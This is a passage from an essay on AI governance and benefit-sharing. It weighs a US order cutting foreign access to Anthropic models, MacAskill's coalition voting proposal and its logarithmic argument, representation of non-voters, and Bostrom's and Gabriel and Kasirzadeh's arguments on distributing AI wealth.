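The interruption probably did limited damage, since users kept Anthropic's other models and got Fable 5 back in under three weeks. But the order made no exception for allies, and some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Leicht argues that officials had a domestic cybersecurity problem, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available, and didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, foreigners can lose access even when nobody in Washington wants to take it from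 them.

Foreign users may have been lucky that Anthropic couldn't check nationality. Americans lost the models too, so the government faced pressure at home to settle the matter. Even the National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos. If companies learn to verify citizenship, a future order could cut off only foreigners, who can't vote against the officials responsible.

MacAskill's coalition would find it harder to cut a country off than the Commerce Department did, because under his proposal, deciding whether a country is in good standing is a major decision that requires two thirds of the votes. However, his draft doesn't specify whether two thirds must agree to recognise a country's good standing or to exclude the country. If recognition needs two thirds, the United States could withhold it from any country by itself.

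Other benefits are harder to withdraw than access over the internet. A government that has spent its dividend on schools keeps the schools, although the project could freeze later payments, as France froze Iran's from Eurodif. A country that has downloaded a model's weights can go on using the model if it has the chips to run it. The members' promise not to attack is probably the least dependable benefit, because outsiders might not learn that it had been broken until the attack was under way, and a project strong enough to win easily would have little to fear from retaliation.

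### Eight orders of magnitude, and one more

If outsiders' benefits are this insecure, giving them a vote looks more valuable. But MacAskill thinks extending votes to everyone gains fairly little compared with avoiding a dictator. In his note on world government for Forethought, he measures the gain in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight, and moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

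The same steps look very different if we count the people they bring in:

| Step | People added | Share of humanity | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler to an American project | 343 million | 4% | 8.5 |
| American project to MacAskill's nine founders | 420 million | 5% | 0.3 |
| Nine founders to everyone | 7.4 billion | 91% | 1.0 |

On the logarithmic scale, the last step is about a tenth of the total gain. By headcount it is nine tenths.

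MacAskill uses the logarithmic scale for moral diversity, meaning how wide a range of moral views has some influence. This makes some sense, because each person added to a group is less likely to bring a view that nobody else in it holds. Suppose one person in a million holds an important moral view that everyone else has missed. A single ruler almost certainly doesn't hold it, but a random group of 760 million people would include about 760 who do. Adding billions more people would do little to make the view available.

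But the members of a coalition aren't a random sample of the world's population. Hindus make up about 15% of humanity but less than 1% of people in the nine founding countries. The coalition would include some Hindus, but they would lose every vote on which they disagreed with the rest, so their views could have almost no influence.

The scale also produces strange results when the numbers are small. Replacing one dictator with a committee of ten counts as a gain of one order of magnitude, about the same as going from the nine founders to all of humanity. Few people would consider these improvements equal. The committee might be somewhat less erratic than the dictator, but it would still leave almost everybody out.

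Counting people also ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose a project must decide whether its model may take over call-centre work. A customer in Ohio might save a dollar, while a worker in Manila might lose her income. A vote that included both countries would count the two people equally, and a vote limited to the coalition would leave out the worker, who has more to lose. Decisions about AI could have many effects like this, because they can change jobs and security risks in countries that have no vote.

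MacAskill's survey figures show 64% of people across 24 countries in favour of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the likeliest coalition members. That is a reason to worry about a simple worldwide majority. But if the 64% held everywhere, and children would answer as adults do, about three billion people would still not favour such rule, and only about half a billion of them live in the nine founding countries. Keeping the other countries out would leave most of the people who agree with MacAskill about democracy without a say.

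The project could also give these countries some votes without giving them control. They could have enough votes, for example, to block the project from using AI against them, while the democracies kept the power to set its other rules. The logarithmic argument covers only the cases of no votes and fully equal votes.

The argument is strongest as a warning about priorities. If campaigning for a worldwide vote made an American dictatorship even slightly more likely, the campaign could easily do more harm than good. MacAskill thinks it might raise that risk, because a worldwide vote would require the United States to give up so much power that it might go ahead alone.

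### Beings that nobody represents

MacAskill adds that most beings whose interests matter would have no vote in either a coalition or a worldwide democracy. Most of them don't exist yet, others are animals, and some may one day be digital minds (software with interests of its own). He concludes that extending the vote to every living adult would include only a small part of those affected.

This doesn't make the exclusion of seven billion people less serious. A Nigerian's complaint about having no vote is no weaker just because someone born in 2300 could make the same one. The Nigerian could also use a vote now, whereas someone else would have to cast one for the unborn person.

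It is more useful to compare the people who would act for those who can't vote. Present voters decide how much weight to give future generations, and a larger electorate might do this better or worse. India has more vegetarians than any other country, so including it might add more people who object to killing animals for food. But voters in poor countries might reasonably care more about income in the next ten years than about the distant future.

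A project could instead give someone the job of speaking for beings without votes. Wales, for example, has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. An AI project could appoint a similar official to review changes to its model specification, or it could write protections for animals and digital minds into the specification. But the official would need real powers, because otherwise the voting members could ignore the advice whenever following it meant giving something up.

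Digital minds are a further difficulty because their owners could copy them to gain votes. MacAskill's fixed national votes would stop anyone from winning this way, but they would also give no additional votes to millions of new digital citizens, even if those citizens had interests as strong as ours.

### One slightly generous owner

Bostrom describes a future in which the breadth of ownership might hardly matter. If AI made the resources of space available, one person could end up owning 1,000 galaxies. Giving away 0.1% of them, a single galaxy of 100 billion stars, would provide each of 8.2 billion people with about 12 stars and whatever orbits them. Bostrom thinks at least one of today's major AI investors is plausibly generous enough to do this. Charities that own parts of AI companies could also make such a gift, as could rich countries through small foreign-aid budgets.

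He himself gives several reasons for doubt. The resources might not be there, or others might have a claim to them. People who are generous now might behave differently after such a huge change. And a promise of future solar systems may not reassure a government that has to decide this year whether to start a race.

The argument that slight generosity would be enough also fails until someone is enormously rich. Paying everyone alive $1,000 a year would cost $8.2 trillion. A donor who gave away 0.1% of his income would need an income of $8,200 trillion a year to cover that, which is almost 70 times the world's current output.

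The present record isn't encouraging. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. Even if these people had no income, bringing them up to $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, less than 1% of world output. Much of the problem is getting help to people under bad governments, and rich donors do give a lot. But extreme poverty still exists, even though the world has long had rich people who are slightly generous.

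The argument's reliability also depends on how many owners there are. Suppose each owner independently has a 1% chance of giving enough to provide for everyone. With 300 owners, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, compared with 1% for a single owner. So even in Bostrom's rich future, it would matter a good deal whether one person or a few hundred controlled the resources, and whether the largest owner could stop the others from giving.

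Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. Letting other doctors copy the design would have saved mothers and babies, but the family kept it secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design for free. In both cases, many lives depended on whether the invention's owner happened to be willing to share it.

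Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people shouldn't have to depend on that kind of luck. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technology, and that this claim is separate from any right to help govern it. They offer five grounds: human rights, the duty to do good, the unfairness of being born in a poor place, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. They accept that no single ground covers every case. The argument from human rights, for example, loses its force once people's basic needs are met.

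*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions another reason to share the benefits of AI, which is that everyone bears some of the risk. This reason applies even to people who contributed nothing to the technology and have nothing to bargain with. It also suggests a minimum for any arrangement, since a project that exposes Bolivians to danger owes them something even if they could never have built AI themselves. But the paper also notes that many international agreements are closer to deals, in which each side gives something up to get something it wants. Bolivia would do badly in a deal, so it would have to rely on the leading countries accepting the moral claim.

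A claim also lets people object when a benefit stops. If the owner of 1,000 galaxies simply gave people some stars, he could later demand obedience for letting them keep the stars. Giving them legal ownership might prevent this, but only if somebody could enforce it against him.

Some things people want depend on rank, so general abundance can't supply enough of them. Only one country can have the strongest army, and a seat on the board is worth less if everybody has one. Bostrom recognises that many people and states have such preferences. For states, the important one is safety, which depends on how much their neighbours have. Twelve solar systems would be more than enough to feed and house anybody, but they wouldn't protect their owner from a neighbour with a hundred trillion.
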